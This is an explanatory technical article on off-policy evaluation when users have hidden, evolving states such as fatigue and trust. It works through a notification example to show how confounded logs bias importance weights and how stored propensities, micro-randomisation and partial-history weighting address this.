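# Off-policy evaluation when users carry latent, evolving state

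## What is off-policy evaluation, and what does a user log leave out?

Off-policy evaluation is the task of estimating how well a decision rule would perform, using records collected under a different rule. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and statisticians work on much the same problem when they evaluate dynamic treatment rules. A hospital may want to know how patients would fare under a new dosing schedule before anyone receives it. A company with a phone app may want to know whether sending fewer notifications would keep more of its users. Both would like to answer these questions using their records of past decisions and results.

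Off-policy evaluation is usually worth the effort because the decisions affect people. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that researchers normally test a decision rule in a simulator, but accurate simulators of human psychology and biology are hard to obtain. Trying the rule on real patients or customers can do harm, especially early on, when little is known about it, so the remaining option is to evaluate it from existing records.

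The main difficulty is that users tire, learn, form habits and change their minds, partly in response to how the system has treated them, and the log records little of this. If whoever made the logged decisions could see some of these changes, the decisions and their results share a cause that is missing from the log.

### The parts of the problem

For example, an app might decide once a day whether to send each user a notification. That decision is the *action*. The *reward* is a number that measures what the company cares about, such as 1 if the user opens the app the next day and 0 otherwise. The *log* records what the app observed about each user each day, what it did and what reward followed. One user's sequence of records is a *trajectory*.

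A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each situation it distinguishes. The *logging policy*, which many papers call the behaviour policy, chose the actions in the log. It may be a program that the company still has, a program whose inputs nobody kept, or a person. The *target policy*, or evaluation policy, is the one being evaluated, and it can use only recorded information. The *propensity* of a logged action is the probability that the logging policy would choose it in that situation. If the app notifies a given type of user on 30 per cent of days, sending a notification has propensity 0.3 and not sending one has propensity 0.7.

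The *horizon* H is the number of decisions over which the company wants to judge the policy. The *policy value* is the expected total reward over that horizon if the target policy π actually ran:

V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H], with every action chosen by π.

Definitions of a policy's value vary a little. Jiang and Xie discount later rewards, so that a visit next month counts for less than a visit tomorrow, while Hu and Wager (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, divide the sum of rewards by the number of steps. Over a horizon of a day or two, the plain sum is enough. More importantly, the expectation is over users in the state the target policy would have left them in. The reward on day 30 comes from a user who has already had 29 days of the target policy, and the log contains no such users.

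For the same reason, evaluation needs *coverage*, which means the log has to contain situations like those the target policy would produce. If the old app contacted every user at least once a week, its log holds no direct evidence about users after a week without contact.

### What a log of people lacks

*Latent user state* means the unrecorded beliefs, habits, mood or preferences that affect how a person responds and that change with past interactions. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) summarises research finding that how receptive someone is to a notification depends on its content and source, their earlier engagement, and what they are doing at the time. An app can store the content, the source and past clicks, but it will often miss what the person was doing.

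Fatigue is a familiar example of what a user log leaves out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) explains that frequent, intrusive notifications can bring people back to a site within hours but drive them away over weeks, because some users tire of them and others switch them off. This makes missing responses in a log hard to interpret, and *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that they may be a sign of disengagement rather than a neutral outcome. *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change* (2023) simulated an exercise programme in which each user had a notification burden, a quadratic function of the messages received. Always notifying users raised their step counts but lowered total reward once the burden was subtracted. The designers could subtract the burden because they had programmed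 it, but a real company doesn't have this number for its users.

Users' trust and habits also change. People form expectations about when to rely on an AI adviser by watching it succeed and fail, and *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites models in which observed reliance arises from latent emotional and behavioural states. In interviews for *Generative Confidants* (2026), eleven people who used AI for emotional support described trusting it more and using it more often over time. One said that after six months, starting a conversation had become more or less automatic.

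*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of some such changes, which interviews cannot do. In the experiment, 992 people each spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days discussing relationship advice with a language model. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model with no personal information, one with summaries of the earlier conversations, or one with a summary of an intake survey. Feelings of closeness to the model, its perceived competence and usefulness, and people's uptake of its advice rose from session to session in all three groups. These increases were small. Closeness rose by 0.15 points a session, about a fifth of the residual standard deviation, and the study found no difference between the groups in that rate.

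For off-policy evaluation, the lack of a difference between the models is as interesting as the rise in closeness. If a user's state drifts the same way under every policy being compared, the ranking of the policies may not change, but it can reverse if the policies push the state in different directions. Uptake of advice gives a faint hint of such a divergence, since it started lower with the survey-informed model than with the plain one and then rose faster, though this result was exploratory and barely significant (p = 0.046). Everyone in the study talked to a model, so it cannot separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering questionnaires about them for five days. The researchers know about closeness only because they asked users about it every day, which ordinary services do not do.

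Evaluators often overlook changes in users' behaviour over time, even when they run experiments. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials in which an algorithm assisted a human decision-maker. Only 51 accounted for the possibility that people behave differently after using the algorithm for a while.

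### Fixed traits and states that actions change

A lifelong dislike of phone notifications and weariness from last week's notifications are both latent, and on any single day they may look the same. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) classify hidden variables by their memory. A *memoryless* variable, such as an accident during treatment, is drawn afresh at each step. A variable with memory, such as fatigue or trust, can depend on its own past and on earlier states and actions. The extreme case is a *global* variable, such as a genetic condition, which stays the same for the whole trajectory.

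A fixed trait that is revealed slowly can look like a state that changes. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) separates the two in its test conversations for language models. A user who asks for a restaurant in New York and then mentions being vegan is revealing an existing preference, whereas moving the search to Brooklyn changes what the user wants. A script fixes both events in advance, so the model cannot influence what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) includes that influence in a formal model, where a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at the next step depend on the current ones, the situation and the AI system's action.

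If the latent variable were a fixed trait, the target policy would start with the same mix of users as the logging policy did, and that mix would not change. When users' states respond to actions, the mix depends partly on the policy, so an evaluator has to estimate both how users in each state respond and how many users would be in each state under the target policy.

### The standard model: a POMDP

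The Markov decision process (MDP), the simplest model of sequential decisions, assumes that the recorded state and current action contain all the information from the past that helps predict the next reward and state. Hu and Wager give an example where this assumption fails. A person's mood lasts from one day to the next and affects their response to a health app's prompts, but the app does not measure it. Yesterday's record therefore helps predict tomorrow, even after accounting for everything the app recorded today.

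A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, restores the assumption by putting the missing piece into a hidden state. Following Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, one step goes like this:

1. The user is in a hidden state uₜ.
2. The state gives rise to an observation zₜ, with probability P(zₜ | uₜ). The log keeps zₜ and lacks uₜ.
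3. The policy in force picks an action aₜ.
4. A reward rₜ follows, which depends on uₜ and aₜ.
5. The user moves to a new hidden state with probability P(uₜ₊₁ | uₜ, aₜ).

The last line includes aₜ because an action can change the user's state, as when a notification makes someone weary. By step t, the *observable history* is hₜ = (z₁, a₁, …, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, zₜ), along with any rewards in the log. Tennenholtz and colleagues let the logging policy depend on uₜ but restrict the target policy to hₜ. This asymmetry is realistic. Software that might replace a doctor, for example, would have only the patient's chart, whereas the doctor saw the patient in person.

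Treating the entire history as the state turns any POMDP into an MDP, but Jiang and Xie explain that this helps little, because the log would then have to cover whole histories. With two actions and two possible observations a day, there are more than a million possible histories after ten days, so hardly any two users would share one. The POMDP is useful because it assumes that the past may matter in ways the log does not show, but only through the present state, which has both recorded and hidden parts.

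### Three kinds of log

How the logged actions were chosen determines whether latent state also distorts the evidence. A causal diagram shows this, with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another.

In the graph of a *fully recorded log*, arrows run from the recorded state to the action, and from the state and action together to the reward and the next state. No other nodes matter. A log of board games can fit this graph, but a log of people hardly ever does.

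In the causal graph of an *unconfounded log*, every arrow into the action starts from something in the log or from pure chance. The graph can include a hidden node for the user's state at every step, with arrows to the observation, the reward and the next hidden state, and an arrow from the action to that next state. Weariness may still affect the next action indirectly, because a weary user stays away and the app reacts to the absence, but the absence is recorded. Hu and Wager formalise the condition as sequential ignorability, under which the probability of each action depends only on the recorded state. Micro-randomised trials meet it by design. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes how these trials repeatedly randomise whether each participant receives a prompt. The probabilities may vary with recorded facts, so an app can withhold prompts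 while someone is driving.

A *confounded log* has one more arrow, from the hidden state to the action. Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrate it with a physician who tends to prescribe an expensive drug to wealthier patients, who would do better on any drug. If the records leave out wealth, the drug looks more effective than it is. In their other example, traffic cameras record how people drive but not how tired they are. If tired drivers drive more slowly and have more accidents, the footage makes fast driving look safe. Software can also produce a confounded log if it acts on a live signal that nobody stored, such as how quickly someone swiped away the last message.

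Papers define the confounder differently. Tennenholtz and colleagues consider a hidden variable that affects the actions and the reward. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) consider one that affects the actions and the transitions to the next state. Kausik and colleagues explicitly assume that the confounder does not affect the reward, arguing that designers often compute rewards from recorded variables. A user's weariness will normally affect the actions, the transitions and the reward.

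The diagram for the target policy lacks the extra arrow because that policy cannot see the hidden state. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) stress in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* that the two policies correspond to different causal graphs, and so to different distributions of trajectories. The evaluator has to use data generated with the arrow to learn what would happen without it.

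### A worked example

Suppose a service decides each day whether to send a notification or hold it back. Each user is either receptive or weary, and starts in either state with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 if the user returns the next day. The invented numbers below describe how users behave under each action.

| State | Action | Chance of returning next day | Chance of being receptive at the next step |
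|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | Send | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Receptive | Hold | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Weary | Send | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weary | Hold | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each day, the service decides whether to notify each user. Given a user's current state and that decision, their next state does not depend on whether they came back. The logging policy had access to the state, and notified receptive users with probability 0.8 and weary users with probability 0.2. The log records notifications and returns, but not which users were weary.

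The two target policies are always send and always hold. Anyone who knows the numbers above can calculate their true values over one step. Always sending is worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40, and always holding is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

The return rate at the second step depends on the mix of users after the first. If everyone receives a notification, the share of receptive users becomes 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40, and after a second notification 0.40 × 0.7 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.34 of users return. If notifications are held for a day, the receptive share becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, and after a second day of holding 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59 of users return. Adding the first-step return rates gives two-step values of 0.40 + 0.34 = 0.74 for always sending and 0.50 + 0.59 = 1.09 for always holding.

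The daily gap between the policies has grown from 0.10 to 0.25 because of habituation. Wang and Baiocchi separate the *immediate effect* of a first exposure from the *habituation effect*, the difference between someone exposed all along and someone exposed for the first time today. A user whom the service leaves alone on the first day and notifies on the second returns with probability 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.49. This is 0.10 below the 0.59 for continued holding, the same immediate loss as on the first day. The remaining 0.15, from 0.49 down to 0.34 for a user notified on both days, is habituation. If both policies ran indefinitely, the receptive share would settle at 0.25 under sending and 0.80 under holding, with daily return rates of 0.25 and 0.68.

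These values depend only on the users and the two target policies, so they would be the same however the log was produced. If the service had stored each user's state, the log would be fully recorded. If it had tossed a fair coin for each notification, the log would be unconfounded, though the states would still be hidden. The actual log is confounded because four out of five notifications on the first day go to receptive users, whereas a coin would have divided them evenly between receptive and weary users. In both cases, the log shows notifications going to half of all users that day.

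## Why does importance weighting fail when logged actions depend on hidden user state?

Importance weighting is the usual way to reuse a log. The evaluator reweights the logged rewards, so if the target policy would take an action twice as often as the logging policy did, each logged instance of that action counts double. The method is appealing in large part because it works without a model of how users think or behave. But it requires the propensity of every logged action, and in a confounded log the propensity depends on a state the evaluator cannot see.

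In the notification example, an evaluator who has only the log would estimate the first day's propensity as 0.5, but the service used 0.8 for receptive users and 0.2 for weary ones. This error is large enough to make the worse policy look better.

### The weight for a whole trajectory

Let b(a | u) be the probability that the logging policy takes action a when the user's hidden state is u, and π(a | h) the probability that the target policy takes it after the recorded history h. In the POMDP, the logging policy produces a complete trajectory, hidden states included, with probability

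P(u₁) · P(z₁ | u₁) · b(a₁ | u₁) · P(r₁ | u₁, a₁) · P(u₂ | u₁, a₁) · …

and so on up to step H. The probability of the same trajectory under the target policy has π(aₜ | hₜ) in place of each b(aₜ | uₜ). Everything else stays the same, because a weary user reacts to a notification in the same way whichever policy sent it. Dividing the target policy's product by the logging policy's cancels every factor that describes the user, and what remains is the importance weight:

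ρ = [π(a₁ | h₁) / b(a₁ | u₁)] × … × [π(a_H | h_H) / b(a_H | u_H)].

If the evaluator multiplies each trajectory's total reward by its ρ and averages over the log, the expected result is V(π). This requires coverage in every hidden state, meaning that the logging policy must have had some chance of taking any action the target policy might take there. Many evaluators use *per-decision* weights, which multiply the reward at step t only by the ratios up to step t, since later actions cannot affect a reward that has already arrived. The expected result is the same, and the estimate is less noisy.

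For always sending over one step, the weight is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a receptive user who got a notification, 1/0.2 = 5 for a weary user who got one, and 0 for anyone who did not. Receptive users with a notification make up 40 per cent of the log and weary users with a notification 10 per cent, so the estimate is

0.40 × 1.25 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40,

which is the true value. The weights work because 0.40 × 1.25 and 0.10 × 5 both equal 0.5. They restore the even mix of receptive and weary users that always sending would have faced.

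Tennenholtz and colleagues derive the same ratio and note that it doesn't solve the problem by itself. Its denominators are probabilities given uₜ, and nobody can estimate those from a log that lacks uₜ.

### What fitted weights estimate

The natural substitute is to fit a model of the logging policy to the recorded history and use its probabilities as the denominators. On the first day of the example there is no history, so the fitted propensity is 0.5 for both actions and the weight is 2. The estimates are

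- always send: 2 × (0.40 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.1) = 0.58
- always hold: 2 × (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2) = 0.32

against true values of 0.40 and 0.50.

0.58 is the return rate among users who received a notification, four out of five of whom were receptive. Over one step, importance weighting with fitted weights averages the reward r(u, a) over P(u | a), the mix of users who got the action, whereas the policy value averages it over P(u), the mix in the whole population. The two agree if the action was unrelated to the hidden state, or if the state doesn't affect the reward.

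Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, write the error as a formula. With b̂ for the fitted propensity, the bias is

E[r · π(a) · (1/b̂(a) − 1/b(a | u))].

For the policy that always sends, receptive users contribute 0.40 × 0.7 × (2 − 1.25) = 0.21 and weary users contribute 0.10 × 0.1 × (2 − 5) = −0.03, for a total error of 0.18. An evaluator cannot calculate this error and subtract it, because the formula uses the true propensity b(a | u), which depends on the hidden state u.

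The problem is worse on the second day. Of the users who got a notification on the first day, 58 per cent are receptive on the second, so the service sends another to 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 54.8 per cent of them. A model fitted to past actions estimates this probability correctly and gives users notified on both days a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.548), or about 3.65. The estimate of the second day's reward is then their return rate, 0.61. For users held on both days, the same calculation gives 0.32.

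| | Always send | Always hold |
|---|---|---|
| One step, true value | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| One step, fitted weights | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Two steps, true value | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| Two steps, fitted weights | 1.19 | 0.64 |

Holding has a true advantage of 0.35 over two days, but the estimate from the fitted weights favors sending by 0.55. The weighted estimates also miss the habituation. Under always sending, the true return rate drops from 0.40 on the first day to 0.34 on the second, while the estimated rate rises from 0.58 to 0.61. The service tended to send a second notification to users whom the first had not worn out, so users with two notifications in the log are disproportionately those who tolerate them.

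A longer record helps only to the extent that it reveals the user's hidden state. If the model of the logging policy also uses whether each person returned after the first day, the two-step estimates become 1.18 and 0.65. The correction is small because a single return or absence is weak evidence of weariness.

### Storing the probability instead of the state

The hidden state u affects the importance weight only through b(a | u), the probability that the service would choose the logged action a in that state. If the service had recorded this probability when it took each action, the evaluator could compute the correct weights without knowing the user's state.

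Chandak, Niekum and colleagues prove this in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) for a general setting in which the logging and target policies can use different partial observations of the true state. Their example is automated loan approval, where an old system may have used race or gender and the law may now forbid its successor to do so. Even if those features are gone from the data, the stored probabilities are enough for an unbiased estimate, with no further adjustment for confounding. The proof is the cancellation above. It covers the entire distribution of total reward, including the average, so an evaluator could also estimate how badly the worst-off tenth of users would fare.

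In the notification example, anyone could work out a user's state from the action and its stored propensity, but the method doesn't rely on this. If weary users were either bored or annoyed, with quite different return rates, and the service notified both groups with probability 0.2, the stored propensities would not distinguish them. A weight of 5 would still restore each group to its proper share of the population.

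Software that randomises its choices can easily record the probability of each action it takes. *Double Clipping* (2023) describes the standard recommender log as containing the context, the action, the reward and the logging policy's probabilities.

However, stored propensities can correct the estimate for always sending only if the service had some chance of notifying users in every state. Suppose it had always notified receptive users and never weary ones. Every stored propensity would be 1, and the estimate for always sending would be 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The log would contain no notifications to weary users, which are worth 0.05, and no weighting can make up for this lack of coverage. The problem would be detectable because the average weight would be 0.5 instead of 1.

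Chandak and colleagues also consider the case where the logging probabilities are missing and the evaluator has to fit them. If the log holds everything the logging policy used, the fitted probabilities give an estimate that is slightly biased in any finite sample but approaches the truth as the log grows. If the log lacks some of that information, the estimate stays biased however large the log gets. The lasting bias therefore comes from the missing information rather than from fitting, and Jeunen and London mention evidence that fitting can even reduce variance.

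### When a person chose the action

When a person made the decisions, the log rarely includes propensities, because people don't choose at random with known probabilities that they could record. A doctor's propensity to prescribe a drug would be the share of times she would prescribe it to patients in exactly the same state, including whatever she noticed but didn't write down. Estimating that share would take many records of the same state, which the log doesn't have. A model fitted to the chart gives her average propensity over everything the chart leaves out. For example, if patients with the same chart are equally likely to be in two hidden states, and she prescribes the drug with probability 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other, the model gives 0.5 for all of them.

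This problem occurs wherever experts act on what they see, as with the physician whose wealthier patients got the expensive drug. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives clinical intuition as another example. In *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, Bennett and Kallus (2021) consider teachers who assign a curriculum each semester based partly on their impression of a pupil's personality or aptitude.

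*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) describes managers who set prices according to unrecorded market conditions, and drivers who brake for bad roads that the sensors missed. It also gives a more worrying example from medicine. Clinicians withdraw treatment when a patient moves to comfort care, but the records may not contain that clinical context. A policy learned from such records can recommend withdrawing treatment when doing so is unsafe.

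Experts can also cause the coverage failure described above, since a doctor who is sure of her judgement may treat every patient in a given state the same way.

Bennett and Kallus conclude that when the logging policy used hidden states, the log does not, in general, determine the policy value without further assumptions.

### When the recorded history is enough

Weights fitted to the recorded history are sometimes correct even in a POMDP. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that they are correct whenever the total reward can be computed from the recorded trajectory and, after any recorded history and action, the next observation has the same distribution under the logging policy as under the target policy.

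The notification log meets the requirement on rewards, because it records who came back, but it does not meet the requirement on observations. If the user's return counts as the next observation, its probability after a notification is 0.58 under the logging policy and 0.40 under always sending. These differ because a notification from the logging policy was a sign that the user was receptive, which is no longer true when everyone is notified. This mismatch cannot arise in an unconfounded log, where the action adds nothing to what the record already reveals about the state. For POMDPs in general, Tennenholtz and colleagues think their condition will almost never hold, and they leave open whether a weaker one would be enough.

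A POMDP with six hidden states and two possible observations shows how large the error can be. Each state has a hidden label, 0 or 1. The logging policy sees the label and picks the matching action with probability 2/3. The target policy sees only the observation and picks the action that matches it with probability 2/3. The rewards depend on a positive number α, and a factor γ between 0 and 1 discounts later rewards.

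| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Logging policy, true value | 0.72α + 0.26γ |
| Target policy, true value | −0.01α + 0.14γ |
| Target policy, estimate from history-based weights | 0.62α + 0.34γ |

The estimate of the target policy's value is too high by 0.63α + 0.20γ, an error that grows without limit as α does. The logging policy is better for every positive α, but the estimate ranks the target policy higher whenever α is below 0.8γ. (The paper's text reverses this inequality, but the values in the table confirm the version given here.) With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the target policy is worth about 0.12 and the logging policy 0.59, while the estimate for the target policy is 0.62.

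A counterexample built by hand shows that large errors can occur but not how common they are, so Tennenholtz and colleagues also simulated a clinic. The log records the patient's medical condition but not the doctor's mood or her impression of how well the patient looks. It also includes noisy signals of these hidden variables, of the kind software might extract from the tone of her notes. A number between 0 and 1, again called α, sets how much the hidden variables influence both the treatment and the reward. At 0 there is no confounding. The researchers generated ten million four-step trajectories in three versions of the clinic and compared history-based weights with their own estimator, which uses the noisy signals as proxies for the hidden variables.

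The first clinic, which they call typical, has randomly drawn coefficients. In this clinic, the error of the history-based weights grew steadily with α. When α was above 0.3, the weighted estimates were higher for the target policy than for the logging policy, even though the logging policy was better. Their own estimator stayed close to the true value throughout. With ten million trajectories of only four steps each, the weights' error is unlikely to be due to chance.

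They found the other two clinics by searching for cases in which their estimator does not clearly win. In one, the estimator's variance rose sharply when confounding was strong. In the other, the history-based weights stayed unbiased despite the confounding. This can happen because errors for different hidden states can have opposite signs, as 0.21 and −0.03 do in the notification example, and with enough states they may cancel. So confounding does not always bias an estimate, but an evaluator with only the log cannot tell whether it has.

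### How recommender logs become confounded

In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo (2025) argue that ordinary engineering practice introduces confounding into recommender systems, even though software made every recommendation from data that the company had. Their main example is a team that tries out a feature and then drops it.

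Suppose a team's recommender system picks items using one user feature. The team adds a second feature, and recommendations improve. A day later, the team decides the second feature isn't worth the engineering effort and trains a new model on the latest log using only the first. But that log comes from the system that used both features. The dropped feature influenced both which items users saw and whether they clicked, so it has become a confounder, even though it is still in the database. In a simulation with five values for each feature, ten items and 400,000 samples, the click rate fell on the day the team deployed the new model. It recovered a day later because the system was then training on a log of items chosen using only the first feature.

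Waiting does not always fix the problem. Merkov and colleagues also simulated an A/B test, which splits users at random between two versions of a system. Version A used one of two features, version B used both, and each version trained on the combined log. Version A performed worse than it should have for as long as the test ran, which biases the comparison in favour of the more complicated version. Training each version on its own log removed the problem but left each with less data.

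Dividing the work between teams can have a similar effect. If one team predicts clicks and another predicts sales after a click, each using different features, the system chooses items using both sets of features. Each team then trains on a log shaped partly by the other team's features.

These simulations covered click-prediction models but not importance weighting. Both approaches, though, mistakenly use the click rate among people who were shown an item as the click rate if everyone had been shown it.

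Propensities are hard to determine in pipelines with several stages. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2021) describes systems in which one stage generates candidates and a more powerful stage ranks them, and methods that correct for the old policy with a learned model of it. If any stage used a signal that the learned model lacks, the fitted propensity is faulty. Storing a probability helps only if it covers the whole pipeline. If an item had a 0.1 chance of reaching a user's shortlist and the ranking stage then chose it with probability 0.5, its propensity was 0.05 rather than 0.5.

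Public datasets often lack the propensities, so researchers estimate them, sometimes assuming that they are the same for every user. Jeunen and London simulated the consequences with two items. One earns an average reward of 0.7 from every user, while the other is a niche item that earns 1 from its fans and nothing from anyone else. Fans make up at most half of the users. The logging policy uses fan status to give each user the better item, except for a fraction ε of mistakes.

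With two million samples, weights based on each item's overall frequency wrongly favoured the niche item unless the logging policy made many mistakes. When exactly half the users are fans, the niche item's true value is 0.5, but the logging policy mostly gives it to fans, so the estimate is 1 − ε, where ε is the policy's error rate. At ε = 0.1 the estimate is 0.9, above the better item's 0.7, and the ranking is correct only when ε exceeds 0.3. The log therefore becomes more misleading as the logging policy gets better at matching items to users.

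Users' own choices also cause confounding, and stored propensities help less with this kind. *PUID* (Li, 2026) considers film ratings. People tend to rate films they enjoyed, and their taste and circumstances affect both whether they rate a film and what rating they give. A company may know the exact probability with which it offered a film, but not the probability that this person would watch and rate it. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (Takahashi, Maru and Shoji, 2025) shows that rewards missing in this way can bias an evaluation of recommendations, and it weights by two propensities, one for the recommendation and one for observing the reward. A similar difficulty arises when people choose which language model to talk to.

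The KuaiRand dataset gives some idea of how strongly a recommender selects its audience. It comes from a short-video platform that occasionally replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared recommended and random showings for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 34 per cent of a video when the recommender had chosen it for them and 13 per cent when it appeared at random.

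Good personalisation from recorded features would produce much of this gap, so the gap does not measure hidden confounding. Zhang and colleagues say that the two sets of showings may also differ in position, timing and the user's state, and they make no causal claim. The comparison does show how far the raw average for recommended videos can be from the average under random showing, even for the same users and videos. An evaluator who weights this log without the true propensities has to assume that the recorded features explain nearly all of the selection.

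Zhang and colleagues also tried subtracting each user's own average, a simple correction that removes stable differences in how much people watch. After they set aside the overall gap between the two logs, the correction reduced the remaining error in the averages for different video categories by only 21 per cent. Subtracting an average cannot remove a user's taste for a particular category or a mood that changes between sessions.

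### Why more data and steadier weights leave the bias in place

More data reduces random error but does not remove confounding bias. In the notification example, the estimate for always sending is the return rate among users who received a notification. With a log of 40 users, its 95 per cent confidence interval would typically run from about 0.36 to 0.80, which includes the true value of 0.40. With 10,000 users, the interval would narrow to between 0.57 and 0.59, which excludes the true value.

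Correct weights behave differently. Zhang and colleagues simulated recommender logs in which they knew the true probabilities, including cases where some kinds of showing were very rare. There the correct weights were so uneven that the log was worth only 5.3 per cent of its nominal size, and they did worse than subtracting user averages, with an error of 0.052 against 0.021. But when the researchers raised the number of showings per user from 60 to 300, the error of the correct weights roughly halved. These errors came from variance, which more data can reduce. (Variance also grows with the horizon, even when every propensity is right.)

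*Clipping*, which caps large weights, also reduces variance. *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual Inference from Biased Data Sets* (2016) truncates weights because very small fitted propensities make an estimate unstable, and notes that bias remains if those propensities differ from the true ones. In the notification example, every fitted weight on the first day is 2, so there are no extreme weights to clip. A cap of 1.5 would lower the estimates to 0.435 for sending and 0.24 for holding, but their order would still be wrong.

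Clipping can bias the estimates even when the weights are correct. With stored propensities and a cap of 2, the estimates would be 0.37 for sending and 0.26 for holding, which again reverses the true order. The large weights belong to weary users who got a notification and receptive users who did not. These rare cases offset the service's selection, so capping their weights brings back the selection bias.

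*Self-normalised* weighting divides the estimate by the average weight, which makes it more stable when a sample happens to contain too many large weights. Jeunen and London prove that fitted weights average 1 for any target policy when the fitted propensities match the overall frequencies of the actions, however strong the confounding. In the example, half the users have weight 2 and half have weight 0, so the average is 1 and dividing by it leaves the bias unchanged.

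The same result makes a common check on data quality unreliable. Correct weights should average 1, so evaluators treat a different average as a warning that the logged propensities are wrong. Fitted weights pass this check automatically. They also pass tests that compare the propensities with how often each action occurs in the log, because the propensities were estimated from those frequencies.

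*Doubly robust* estimators combine the weights with a model that predicts rewards, and they are right if either part is right. Li restates a theorem that they remain biased under hidden confounding even if the evaluator fits the propensity given recorded features exactly. In the example, the reward model offers no protection because it is fitted to the same log and predicts a return rate of 0.58 after a notification. The weights are used to correct for any average difference between that prediction and the logged returns, but there is none because both come from the same selected group of users, so the estimate stays at 0.58. By the same theorem, both kinds of estimator are unbiased with the true propensity, but Li considers it infeasible to estimate that propensity accurately without strong assumptions when the confounder is entirely missing from the data.

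## What changes when the logging policy saw only what was logged?

If the logging policy used only recorded information, latent user state no longer biases the importance weights. The weighted estimate is right on average even if users tire, form habits or lose trust in ways the log doesn't record. The difficulty is now variance, because over more than a few days, correct weights can be so uneven that even a very large log gives a poor estimate.

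### Why the weights are unbiased

The weights are unbiased because of sequential ignorability, which some papers call sequential unconfoundedness. Hu and Wager write it as

P(aₜ = a | z₁, u₁, r₁, …, zₜ, uₜ) = b(a | zₜ).

The left side conditions on the user's hidden states and the right side does not, so seeing those states would not help anyone predict the logged actions. Hu and Wager let the logging policy use only the current observation, but unbiasedness also holds if the policy used the whole recorded history hₜ. They assume the evaluator knows b, which is realistic when software randomised the actions, as in a micro-randomised trial.

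Unbiasedness follows from the same cancellation as before, except that the denominators b(aₜ | uₜ) become b(aₜ | hₜ), which the evaluator can compute.

Suppose the notification service had tossed a fair coin for each user each day. On the first day, half of the receptive users and half of the weary ones would get a notification, and each of them would have weight 2 in the estimate for always sending. The estimated return rate is 2 × (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.40. By the second day, a quarter of users have had two notifications. Each has weight 4, and 34 per cent of them return, so the estimate is 4 × 0.25 × 0.34 = 0.34. Both estimates match the true values, including the drop from habituation, and the evaluator doesn't need a model of weariness to get them.

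### The cost of long histories

In this log, a user's weight doubles with each day of an unbroken run of notifications. After ten days, only one user in 1,024 has had such a run, and that user counts 1,024 times. A log of 10,000 users would contain about ten of them. After 30 days the weight exceeds a billion, and the log would almost certainly contain no user with an unbroken run. The average squared weight, which drives the variance, is 2^H over H days. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (Zhang and Jiang, 2025) points out that if every logged action had a probability of at least 1/C, the amount of data importance sampling needs grows like C^H.

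Even when each day's action is assigned at random, the states that a sustained policy would eventually produce can be rare in the data. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (2025) calls this a problem of intertemporal overlap.

An evaluator can avoid the long products by treating the latest observation as the user's full state. An MDP method then only has to learn what tends to follow each observation and action, and it can learn from every day in the log. But this simplification brings back the bias. Suppose the evaluator of the coin-toss log uses whether a user returned yesterday as the state, and estimates how often users return given that state and today's action. The fitted model predicts long-run daily return rates of 0.42 under always sending and 0.55 under always holding, while the true rates are 0.25 and 0.68.

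The model is wrong because it treats everyone who came back yesterday as alike. Someone who has had a notification every day for weeks is more likely to be tired of them than someone with the same record in the coin-toss log, so the model misses most of the habituation. A larger log would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

### Weighting only the recent past

*Partial-history importance weighting*, which Hu and Wager proposed in 2023, is a compromise between these two methods. It weights each reward by the recent actions and ignores older ones, on the assumption that their influence on the user has faded. With n users observed for T days each, the estimator with window k is

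V̂(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/(T − k)) Σₜ₌ₖ₊₁ᵀ (wᵢ,ₜ₋ₖ × … × wᵢ,ₜ) · rᵢ,ₜ, where w = π(a | z) / b(a | z).

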